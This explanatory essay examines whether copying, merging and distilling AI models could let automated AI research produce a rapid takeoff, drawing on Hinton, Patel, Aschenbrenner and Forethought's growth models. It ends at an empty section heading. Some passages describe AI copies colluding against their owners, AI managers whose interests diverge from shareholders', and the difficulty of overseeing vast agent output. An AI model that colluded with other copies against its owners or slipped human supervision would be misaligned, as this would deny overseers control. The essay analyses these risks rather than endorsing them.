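# Copying, merging and distilling AI systems, and whether this leads to a rapid takeoff

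## What it means to copy, merge or distil an AI system

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers. Its developers set those numbers by training the network on examples, not by writing them by hand. Because the numbers are stored in an ordinary computer file, a developer can duplicate them exactly, combine them with the numbers of a related network, or use one network to train another. Nobody can do this with a human brain. Some researchers and writers conclude that large groups of AI copies will cooperate in ways people cannot, and that AI will then go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or a few years. Others think extra copies soon stop helping, however little they cost. Much of this dispute depends on what these operations do to a network, which this section explains mostly through a single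 example.

### A model of a trillion weights

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model anyone can download, in July 2025. According to *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running it with vLLM's open-source software, the model has about a trillion weights of eight bits (one byte) each. That is no longer especially large, as the model card for a 2026 successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion.

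A weight is the strength of one connection between two of the network's simple processing units. An observer can learn almost nothing from a single weight, but together the weights determine how the model responds to text. The model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and at each step it produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

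Training sets the weights. The developers feed the model a stretch of text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and calculate a gradient, which lists the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error. For Kimi K2, this list has a trillion entries. They apply the changes and move on to the next stretch. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

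The model's weights store what it has learned by the end of training. Its context is the text and other input it is currently working with, including its own earlier output. The maximum length of a context is 131,072 tokens (about 98,000 words) for Kimi K2 and eight times that for Kimi K3. Reading a context doesn't change the weights, and the context is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it. Developers therefore often have the model write notes to a file. *From Deliberately Constructed Systemic Representations of the World of Activity to Dialogue* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of how these notes "get pulled back into the context window at later times".

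Most of the argument about copies concerns agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, plan towards goals, work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for instance by creating files or delegating to other agents. An agent is usually the same kind of model with extra software, called scaffolding, that connects it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor and feeds the results back into its context. Several agents working on one task form an agent team, and people often call a large team a swarm.

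Suppose an agent built on Kimi K2 has spent a day repairing a company's billing software. It consists of a trillion weights, unchanged since training, plus whatever it has read and written that day.

### Copying

At one byte per weight, the file comes to a terabyte. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, found that the actual download was close to that, at 958.52 gigabytes. A network link of 100 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so it can transfer the whole model in about 80 seconds.

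Laboratories already move models like this routinely, and faster. In reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good attempts at a task, one group of machines produces the attempts while another adjusts the weights, and the attempts should come from a recent version of the model. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, timed the transfer of updated weights for Kimi K2. They used 16 bits per weight, which doubles the file to two terabytes. Sending the weights from 32 training machines to four running copies spread over another 16 machines took 7.53 seconds. They estimate that their set-up could do it in about five seconds at best, and that the network could in principle do it in 1.25 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds for a transfer from 256 processors to 128 with a model of the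 same size.

A plain copy of the file matches the original bit for bit. The last transfer was not an exact copy, because it converted the weights from 16-bit to 8-bit, which rounded them. Developers accept this rounding because it saves memory, but the rounded model is only closely similar to the original.

Most of the expense of a copy comes from running it. The vLLM guide lists 16 high-end processors as the smallest cluster for running Kimi K2 with a long context, mostly because of memory. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes each hold 1.28 terabytes, which is enough for the weights and leaves modest room for contexts. But one set of weights in memory can serve many sessions at once, and one of the guide's sample configurations sets a limit of 256 simultaneous requests. A "copy" in this debate, also called an instance, therefore means one running version of the model with its own context, whether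 or not it has its own file. Whether a million copies can run depends much more on the supply of processors than on disk space.

If the company copies only the weights of its billing agent, it gets the agent as it was before the day began, able to program but unfamiliar with this particular software. If it also saves the context, the copy has the day's work available and can start where the first agent stopped. Saving the context takes little extra storage, since ninety-eight thousand words of text take up well under a megabyte, less than a millionth of the space of the weights.

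When a senior engineer retires, the successor inherits documents and perhaps some weeks of conversation, and has to learn the rest through study and practice. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems as capable as people. He points out that teaching people their jobs takes years and sometimes decades, whereas a copied AI engineer would arrive with its skills, judgement and tacit knowledge (what experts know but can't write down) intact. Copying also spreads the cost of development. If a model cost $500 million to develop, that would come to $500,000 per copy for a thousand copies, and $500 per copy for a million. Patel adds that "the marginal copy costs pennies". This seems right for the file but too low for a running copy, which needs its share of a cluster for as long as it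 works, and Patel himself names computing power as the limit that remains.

Two copies with the same weights and the same saved context soon diverge, partly because people give them different work and partly because each token is drawn at random. Suppose the billing agent is about to name the likely source of a fault, and the model gives 60% to "database", 30% to "network" and 10% to "server". Two copies that draw independently will choose the same word with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so they are slightly more likely than not to choose different words. If one then inspects the database and the other the network, each reads what it finds there, and an hour later their contexts have little in common. Bengio and colleagues list inconsistent output from identical input among the current weaknesses of AI systems. Some of this variety may be useful in a group of copies, since there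 is little point in a thousand copies trying the same thing.

All of this divergence is in the contexts, though. The two agents' weights remain identical, and if both sessions end without a saved record, everything that set the agents apart is lost. The weights diverge only if a developer trains each copy further on its own experience. Continual learning means changing a model's weights, or some equally lasting store, from experience after release. Without it, copies have only text to pool.

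### Merging, distilling and communicating directly

Merging combines the weights, or the weight changes, of several copies into one model. It is exact when identical copies each compute a gradient on an equal share of the data, the developers average the gradients, and every copy applies the same change. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one model had processed all the data together. If the copies instead train separately for a long time and the developers average the finished weights, the merged model may be unable to do things that the individual copies could. How much ability it keeps depends on the merging method and on how far the copies have drifted apart.

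Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It usually loses information, because the student sees only the teacher's outputs on a chosen set of examples and is often smaller. It can still work with very little data. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from stronger ones. They also observe that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it spreads capability more readily than it improves the best models.

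Direct communication means that one model passes its internal numbers to another without first turning them into words. This is attractive because the internal numbers hold far more data than the words do. The model card for Kimi K3 lists a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so each token the model picks carries at most about 17 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 160,000). Internally, the model represents each token by 7,168 numbers, or roughly 115,000 bits at 16 bits each. Between identical copies, those numbers can arrive exactly and play the same role in both, but different models need some form of translation, which may lose a lot. It is also unclear from these figures how much of the 115,000 bits is information that a receiver could use.

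Patel uses the term "collective advantages" for what AI systems might gain from being copied, merged and distilled. These benefits come from being digital and don't depend on how clever any one copy is. His essay is openly speculative, and he gives only a 25% chance that it is roughly right about how such companies would work.

### Unhobbling

The term "unhobbling" comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. He split progress in AI into three parts: more computing power, better training algorithms, and unhobbling, by which he meant removing obvious limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has.

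The idea is easiest to see in his own illustration. A person who had to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that came to mind would usually fail, and until shortly before he wrote, people used language models in just that way. Asking the model to write out its steps first, a technique known as chain of thought, produced much better answers from the same weights. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the essay's opening chapter, offers further cases:

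- Training on human ratings of answers made a small model as popular with raters as an untreated model more than a hundred times its size.
- GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, solved about 2% of the real software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench, and 14 to 23% inside the scaffolding of an agent called Devin.
- Longer contexts, which grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, let a model take in a large part of a program before changing it.

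Aschenbrenner also counted tools such as web browsers, and improvements to the later stages of training, as unhobbling. Some of these change the model's weights, so the line between unhobbling a model and teaching it something new is not perfectly sharp, but the emphasis is on releasing abilities the model already has. He cites results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which better late-stage training, tools and scaffolding raised the same underlying GPT-4's score on a set of agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

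His June 2024 list of remaining limits is now out of date. He wrote that models had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer, mostly did not think before they answered, and could not work on a problem alone for a day. By early 2026 Bengio and colleagues were describing "reasoning systems" that routinely work through intermediate steps, and agents with browsers, computer interfaces and a form of memory.

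Neither of Aschenbrenner's lists includes copying or merging, so calling them unhobbling extends his use of the word. His closest example is scaffolding in which one model makes a plan, another proposes solutions and a third criticises them. The word extends fairly naturally to that sort of teamwork, which may draw out abilities that each copy already has. It fits merging less well, because a model that absorbs what a thousand copies learned in a thousand workplaces gains knowledge that none of them had alone, which is closer to ordinary learning than to removing a hobble.

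### Takeoff

Takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human level to far above it. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, puts the end point at a system capable enough "to control the fate of civilization". It calls a takeoff "soft", as opposed to "hard", if it lasts years or decades.

Writers disagree about how fast a takeoff must be to count as rapid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out three speeds in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of the relevant chapter, gives them as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to leave governments and other institutions time to react, and a fast one to leave hardly any. But his labels can mislead a reader of the current debate. Aschenbrenner's forecast that hundreds of millions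 of automated researchers could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, while arguments about copies would generally call it rapid, meaning a rise that takes months or a few years.

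## Why digital minds might cooperate better than people

People who work together never share most of what they know, and they share the rest slowly, through speech and writing. Optimists about advanced AI and people alarmed by it often agree that copies of a program could, in principle, share everything they know. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics after decades of work on neural networks, finds this alarming, while Patel uses it to imagine how companies will work.

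### Hinton's mortal computers

Any computer of the right type can run the same program. According to Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, making this possible takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. He describes an alternative in which designers build a learning machine from low-power analog circuits, each with small quirks, and let the learning procedure exploit those quirks. What the machine learned would work only on that machine and disappear when it broke. Hinton calls such computation "mortal" and thinks brains work this way.

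In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton added that even a full record of the connection strengths in one person's brain would be useless to anyone else, because other people's neurons work a little differently and connect differently. People can pass their knowledge on only through behaviour. A pupil watches and listens, and adjusts until the results resemble the teacher's. This is essentially distillation, and Hinton calls it "a slow and painful process".

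Thousands of digital copies can each study different data, then merge what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton called this "very democratic" on Alex Kantrowitz's podcast, in a passage that appears in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*. He believes this is why a chatbot can know thousands of times more than any one person, even though it has perhaps one trillion connections and a brain has about 100 trillion.

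Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits, while copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange something like a trillion bits when they average their weights. One such exchange moves as much data as ten billion sentences. A person talking nonstop at Hinton's estimated rate of 10 bits per second would need about 3,200 years to convey that much.

His figure of "trillions of bits a second" for the copies is realistic inside a data centre. The Kimi K2 transfer described earlier ran at about two trillion bits per second, though it only delivered new weights and didn't average anything. On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, a trillion bits would take almost three hours. Hinton told an interviewer that digital copies are "billions of times better" at sharing information, but the abstract for his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol that year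 has "millions of times".

A more serious difficulty is that the size of a weight change overstates how much useful knowledge it carries. Suppose one copy reads a manual of 98,000 words, which fills the whole context of Kimi K2. At 17 bits per token, the manual contains at most 2.2 million bits. The gradient that the copy computes from it has a trillion entries, but any other copy could compute the same gradient from the manual, because it already has the same weights. At one bit per entry, the gradient's trillion bits therefore contain at most 2.2 million bits of new information, or about one in 450,000. Meanwhile, the human sentence may be more useful than its size of 100 bits implies. Hearing "The bridge is closed" can change a driver's plans for the whole day, because the driver already knows so much about bridges and roads.

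The exchange saves work because a copy that receives the weight change doesn't have to read the manual, as a human colleague would. If a thousand copies divide up a library, each reads a thousandth of it and all of them benefit from the whole. The advantage is then roughly equal to the number of copies, which is much closer to Hinton's estimate of what chatbots know than the ratio of ten billion is. AI laboratories already have this advantage while they train a model, but copies of a released model with fixed weights don't get it from their daily work.

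### Patel's automated firm

Hinton's argument is about how copies learn, while *What fully automated firms will look like* is about what they could do together. Patel published it in 2025 after developing it with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He guesses there is a 25% chance that companies would work the way he describes once AI is as capable as people, but that figure doesn't cover whether or when that will happen.

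Patel starts with copying, which he applies to whole teams as well as single engineers. A company that found an unusually good group, like the early staff of SpaceX, could put the same group on a thousand projects at once. It could also copy its managers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally supervise 200,000 employees, but copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's software and answer every customer. Patel thinks a company of Google's size could then run much more like "the product of a single mind".

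Patel says such a company would have no principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what goes wrong when workers' aims differ from their employer's. Patel also counts employees who mean well but lack the judgement to see what matters most as part of the problem. Copies would plausibly have equally good judgement, since they have the same weights. It's less clear that they would have a common aim. Twins who both want the last seat on a plane will quarrel because they have the same desire. Copies that each cared most about their own department could quarrel in much the same way.

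Copies might also agree among themselves on something the owners don't want. Patel concedes a version of this in a footnote. He expects conflicts of interest to get worse between the AI managers, who would know everything about the company, and the shareholders, who would know "roughly nothing". Conflict between the company and its owners would then replace conflict inside the company, and may be harder to notice. Experiments would be needed to find out how copies actually behave towards one another.

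Patel next imagines a central model, "mega-Sundar", that absorbs what all the copies learn from customers, engineering decisions and markets, and he expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". He compares this model to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. The central model could average weight changes as Hinton describes, but it could also read written summaries, receive other models' internal numbers directly, or have particular facts edited into its weights.

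Patel explains why this would matter so much by citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who treats societies as "collective brains" in *The WEIRDest People in the World*. Henrich argues that some societies innovate more than others largely because information passes more freely among many engaged minds and from one generation to the next. Patel adds that population size seems to have been the main influence on how fast societies produced ideas over thousands of years. A firm with millions of AI workers, each able to share everything with every other, would be far ahead in both population and the flow of information.

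This argument is weaker if the copies are too similar. Henrich's engaged minds belong to people with different upbringings, trades and blind spots, while a million copies of one model would have much less variety. Patel lists lucky mistakes among the sources of new ideas, but copies that tend to make the same mistakes would have fewer chances of making a lucky one. Their different experiences would add some variety over time, although merging might then remove part of it.

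The history is also open to dispute. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on a chapter of Bostrom's book, one reader reported counting important advances on four lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. The reader blamed a shortage of attention, since researchers can read only so many papers. A second commenter, who had worked on graphene, answered that the easy discoveries were gone and that each of their own experiments had been much harder than the one before. Neither produced published data, so this is weak evidence about history. But a workforce of copies with a shared memory could help enormously if attention is what holds science back, and much less if the remaining problems are simply harder.

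Patel expects the firm to concentrate its computing power on the most valuable decisions. He suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on the thinking of mega-Sundar, the central model. Before bidding for eBay, for example, the model might simulate three years of the market, including the US competition regulator's response, and then evaluate 1,000 alternative strategies. This only helps if the simulations are accurate, because a thousand runs of a mistaken model of the regulator would mostly repeat the mistake. Patel gives no evidence about how accurate the simulations could become.

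The central model would also distil smaller specialists, such as a data-centre operator with a deep understanding of every component in its cluster. Patel suspects that these specialists would differ in their skills, which seem to need many weights, but would share most factual knowledge, which needs few. He cites Llama-7B, which he says already holds more knowledge of both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert, with seven billion weights. Seven billion weights would be 0.7% of a worker with a trillion.

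Patel considers evolution the most profound difference between automated and human firms. He takes the idea from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent companies don't clone themselves until their descendants fill every market. Branwen's answer was that companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people. An investor in automated firms could put a hundred copies of a gifted founder in a hundred industries, give each $100 million, and use the most successful as templates for new companies. This process needs a reliable measure of success, and Patel and Branwen think profit and loss provides one.

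Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that companies exist to save transaction costs, such as the cost of hiring workers anew each day. Firms grow when coordinating work inside them becomes cheaper, so Patel expects automated firms to be much larger than today's. He doesn't think it inevitable that one firm will take over the whole economy, because a company's internal plans can drift away from market demand. Coase's account gives another reason to doubt it. A company's size depends on how the cost of doing something inside compares with the cost of buying it outside, and AI could lower both. It could make buying outside cheaper by finding suppliers and negotiating contracts at very little cost. Two companies that rent the same model might even have copies of it negotiating with each other.

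### Earlier versions of the argument

Most of these ideas predate chatbots. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) wrote about "uploads", software models of particular human brains. A copy of an upload could start work at once. Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who is willing to be copied as long as each copy can earn an acceptable living. Her copies would keep entering the market until lawyers' wages fell to about the lowest level she would accept. By then, a large share of contract lawyers would be copies of her.

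Hanson also thought of copying whole teams, which he called "team families". He was more cautious than Patel about how well copies would get along. Some families might be very loyal, he wrote, "while others might fight constantly". He warned that members of a large family might think too much alike to do well in creative trades, though he saw advantages in standardised workers for a field like contract law, where reputation matters. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group.

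*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) groups the cooperative advantages under four headings: copyability, perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills. Sotala uses the economist Mancur Olson's work on large groups to show where human cooperation fails. When everyone will benefit from a result and each person's contribution is tiny, each has a reason to leave the effort to others. Designers could avoid this by building minds with no self-interest, which is easier to imagine when many copies exist and the loss of one hardly matters. On this account, cooperation depends on how designers build the minds, and copying alone would not guarantee it.

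Sotala argues that copies could communicate better than people because people attach somewhat different concepts to the same words, while copies would have very similar concepts. Skills might also be shared as modules, so that once one mind had mastered something, every other could install it. But he notes that copying depends on having enough hardware, and that nearly all the other advantages depend on being able to understand and modify the minds. That is hard with a neural network, because one can learn almost nothing from a single weight.

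Sotala also reports an objection from James Bach, who argued that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. If so, AI would make them stronger without changing their nature. Sotala replied that human organisations cannot use the cooperative advantages of digital minds, and that they lose efficiency as they grow and can be captured by small interest groups.

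Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a "collective superintelligence" as many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. *Superintelligence 5* lists duplication, shared memories and the well-aligned goals that might result from duplication among the advantages Bostrom saw in digital minds. Bostrom's collective is best at work that divides into parts. As an example of where groups struggle, *Superintelligence 5* describes looking for a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

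### The claims the argument depends on

These writers combine several factual claims that could turn out true or false independently. A company could copy its best engineer a thousand times even if merging proved impossible, and it would still gain a great deal of skilled labour. A rapid takeoff requires more than that. The full argument needs all of the following:

1. Developers can merge what separate copies have learned without losing much of it, even after the copies have spent a long time on different work.
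2. Distilled specialists keep the judgement of the original as well as its more obvious abilities.
3. Copies work together better when they exchange internal numbers than when they write to each other. Patel has some doubt about this himself, and suggests in a footnote that having to put a thought into separate tokens may usefully compress it into an insight.
4. A team of copies achieves more than one copy could with the same computing power.
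5. Copies share an aim that their owners also want, and differ enough to catch one another's mistakes.
6. There are enough processors to run very large numbers of copies.
7. AI research speeds up substantially when more copies work on it at once. A laboratory with perfectly cooperative researchers might still have to wait months for a training run to finish.

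## The case for a rapid takeoff inside an AI laboratory

An AI system that could do AI research could work on its own successor, and the company that owned it could run as many copies as its processors allowed. If the successor were better at research or cheaper to run, the next round of improvement would come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described this kind of loop in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Recent versions of the argument include estimates of how many copies a laboratory could run and how much extra copies would speed up the work.

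### Counting the researchers

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimates that automated AI research could soon have the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. A leading laboratory had a few hundred people in 2024, when he wrote the chapter.

Such counts divide the computing power available by the computing power that one working copy needs. Aschenbrenner does this with prices:

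1. By 2027 there are tens of millions of processors as powerful as Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour. Thirty million of them would cost $30 million an hour.
2. OpenAI charged about $0.03 for 1,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so a dollar buys 33,000 tokens and $30 million buys about a trillion.
3. A person thinks at perhaps 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. A trillion tokens an hour therefore matches 170 million people, which Aschenbrenner rounds to 200 million.
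4. Reserving half of the processors for experiments leaves 100 million.

The third step is the least certain. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, considers 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day. He is concerned about supervision, since a thousand people reading full time could read only about 100 million words a day. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, those agents would equal six million researchers, but this is right only if a token of a model's reasoning is worth as much as a token of human thought.

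Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, allow that an early automated researcher might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. At that rate, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect the gap to close quickly, because they estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every six months.

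Eth and Davidson estimate that the processors used to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. This number rises as models grow. If a developer spends 100 times as much computation on training, the best size for the model is only about ten times larger. Each copy then needs ten times as much computation to run, so the processors that trained the model can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. In *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours also estimates that existing data centres could run millions of automated engineers, and puts the human workforce in frontier AI at under 10,000.

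Davidson would compare the copies with a much smaller group, because he thinks perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations, as he told the news site Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself*. A million copies as good as those researchers would outnumber them by at least 10,000 to one, compared with 100 to one for everyone in the field.

Aschenbrenner thinks the copies would have other advantages. Each could read every paper on machine learning and study every experiment the laboratory had run. They could spend the equivalent of decades checking code for mistakes. Like Patel, he expects that a laboratory could teach one system the job and then copy it, and that the copies would share what they learned.

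A laboratory could also run fewer copies at higher speed. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that the computing power used for 125 ordinary copies could instead run one copy 25 times as fast. This reduces total output by four fifths, but the extra speed helps with work that can't be divided among copies. Aschenbrenner imagines about a million automated researchers working at 100 times human speed.

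### A model of the feedback loop

A million researchers may not make discoveries a million times as fast as one. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, a non-profit research organisation, study the problem with a standard model from the economics of growth. In its simple form, the model is

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where

- A is the quality of the AI software, and g is its growth rate, for example in per cent per month;
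- L is the number of AI researchers at work;
- λ, the parallelisation exponent, measures how much research output grows with the number of researchers working at once;
- β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves;
- c is a constant that sets the scale.

λ is normally below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and a laboratory replaces 100 leading researchers with a million equally good copies. It has 10,000 times as many researchers, and 10,000^0.5 is 100, so progress becomes 100 times as fast. The copies do the work of 100 times as many researchers who never got in each other's way. If λ were 0.2, progress would be only about six times as fast.

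That is a single jump. Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on what the better software does for the next round. Forethought measures A so that it doubles when the same processors can run twice as many equally good copies, or when each copy improves by an amount that is just as useful for research. The rest follows in three steps:

1. With the hardware fixed, L grows in proportion to A, so L = d × A for some constant d.
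2. Putting this into the model gives g = c × (d × A)^λ × A^(−β), which simplifies to a constant times A^(λ − β).
3. Each time A doubles, the growth rate is therefore 2^(λ − β) times what it was before.

If λ is larger than β, this factor is above 1 and growth speeds up. If they are equal, growth continues at a steady rate. Lermen gets this result by assuming that AI research ability grows in proportion to itself. If λ is smaller, growth slows.

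Eth and Davidson illustrate the two outcomes with a laboratory that starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings get faster, lasting 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months, so the model must break down at some point. In this example λ is 1, because two researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one. β is about 1.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

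### Forethought's estimates

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) add computing power for experiments to the model. They replace L with L^α × C^(1 − α), where C is that computing power and α is the relative importance of researchers. If C stays fixed, the exponent on the number of researchers falls from λ to αλ, and growth speeds up only if αλ exceeds β. They call αλ/β the returns to software research, r, so the condition becomes r > 1.

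Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, so αλ is 0.3 and r is 1.2. In the earlier example, where λ was 0.5, the million copies made progress 100 times as fast. Including experiments, with α at 0.5, reduces that to ten times.

Aschenbrenner's forecast is more cautious than this model. He expects a million times as much research effort to speed up progress tenfold, which implies an exponent of only about 0.17. An exponent of 0.3 would give a speed-up of about 63 times. If β is 0.25, an exponent of 0.17 means that progress starts to slow right after the initial jump. But once A had risen 100,000-fold, progress would still be almost four times as fast as before the automation. This fits his argument that the initial jump could outweigh diminishing returns for a long time.

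Davidson and Houlden simulate a laboratory that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the model, λ reduces the benefit of having more copies but not the benefit of speed. The extra copies make software progress about 2.8 times as fast (30^0.3), and the extra speed makes it about 5.5 times as fast (30^0.5). Together they make it about 15 times as fast. After also considering surveys of researchers, they settle on a speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

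Their estimate of r starts from history. They treat r as the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles, and adjust a figure from the research group Epoch AI:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition, against the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
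| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are judgements. If only the doubling in the second row were removed, r would end up below 1. Epoch AI's estimates of r for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, about 58% of the range lies above 1, which is why they give a roughly 60% chance that progress at first accelerates.

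The simulation also assumes a limit on how good software can get. Davidson and Houlden place this limit between 6 and 16 years of progress away, at the recent pace, and let r fall to zero as software approaches it. Drawing random values from all these ranges, they find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of AI progress here includes both software and hardware progress, which they credit with half each, although the simulation holds hardware fixed. Eth and Davidson had earlier estimated a 30 to 60% chance of an explosion under similar conditions.

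At the median values, little of the speed comes from acceleration. With r at 1.2, each doubling of software takes only 3% less time than the last, and r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. Most of the extra progress comes from the first eightfold jump. So even a "fizzle" in Forethought's sense could be a rapid takeoff by ordinary standards if the first jump were large enough.

The value of λ affects both the jump and what follows, and Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for it. Collective advantages enter the model through λ. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to get in each other's way less than people do, because AI researchers can be exact duplicates and share databases. With the other medians unchanged, a λ of 0.8 would raise r to 1.6. If copies mostly repeated each other's ideas and λ were 0.4, r would be 0.8.

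### Scarce computing power for experiments

Much of AI research consists of experiments that involve training models. If a laboratory ran a million copies without adding processors, the copies would have to share the existing ones and might spend most of their time waiting. Aschenbrenner considers this shortage of computing power the most important bottleneck, and Davidson told Transformer that it was "the strongest objection". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in the same article that automating research effort was useful but would not by itself "drive this enormous capabilities progress".

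Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity above 1 makes researchers and computing power substitutes, and one below 1 makes them complements, like cooks and ovens. Suppose that both start out equally important, and that a laboratory gets 10,000 times as much research labour but no more computing power:

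| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in combined research input |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 2,550 times |
| 1 | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

The figures leave out any further loss from λ. With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many copies could at most double the research input. Forethought's model assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, so its results depend heavily on a number that nobody has established precisely.

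Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two are substitutes. They are complements in a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the leading systems because an experiment on a small system may reveal little about a much larger one. The same data therefore support either side, depending on how large an experiment has to be to be useful.

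Forethought's main reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Eth and Davidson add that researchers can often predict large results from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Copies could also check designs more carefully, stop failing experiments early, and focus on scaffolding and prompting, which need little computing power. But Eth and Davidson concede that if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models, running more small ones may not help much. They lowered their estimate of r from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware.

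Davidson and Houlden point out that past growth in computing power did not let laboratories run more experiments at the largest scale, because the leading models grew as well. Software still improved. This is some evidence that progress doesn't require a growing number of large experiments, though it leaves open whether 10,000 times as many researchers could have got much more out of the same experiments.

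Aschenbrenner also reports a different argument, made by his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the laboratories produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that few academics work on the right problems and that they don't know the laboratories' unpublished methods. He also mentions a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI without pulling far ahead. Since academics lacked both computing power and knowledge, we can't tell from their example which mattered more, but automated researchers inside a laboratory would at least have the knowledge.

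Training time is a related obstacle, because the largest runs take months. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. When Davidson and Houlden added this kind of trade-off to their simulation, the results barely changed.

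### What the 2026 models add

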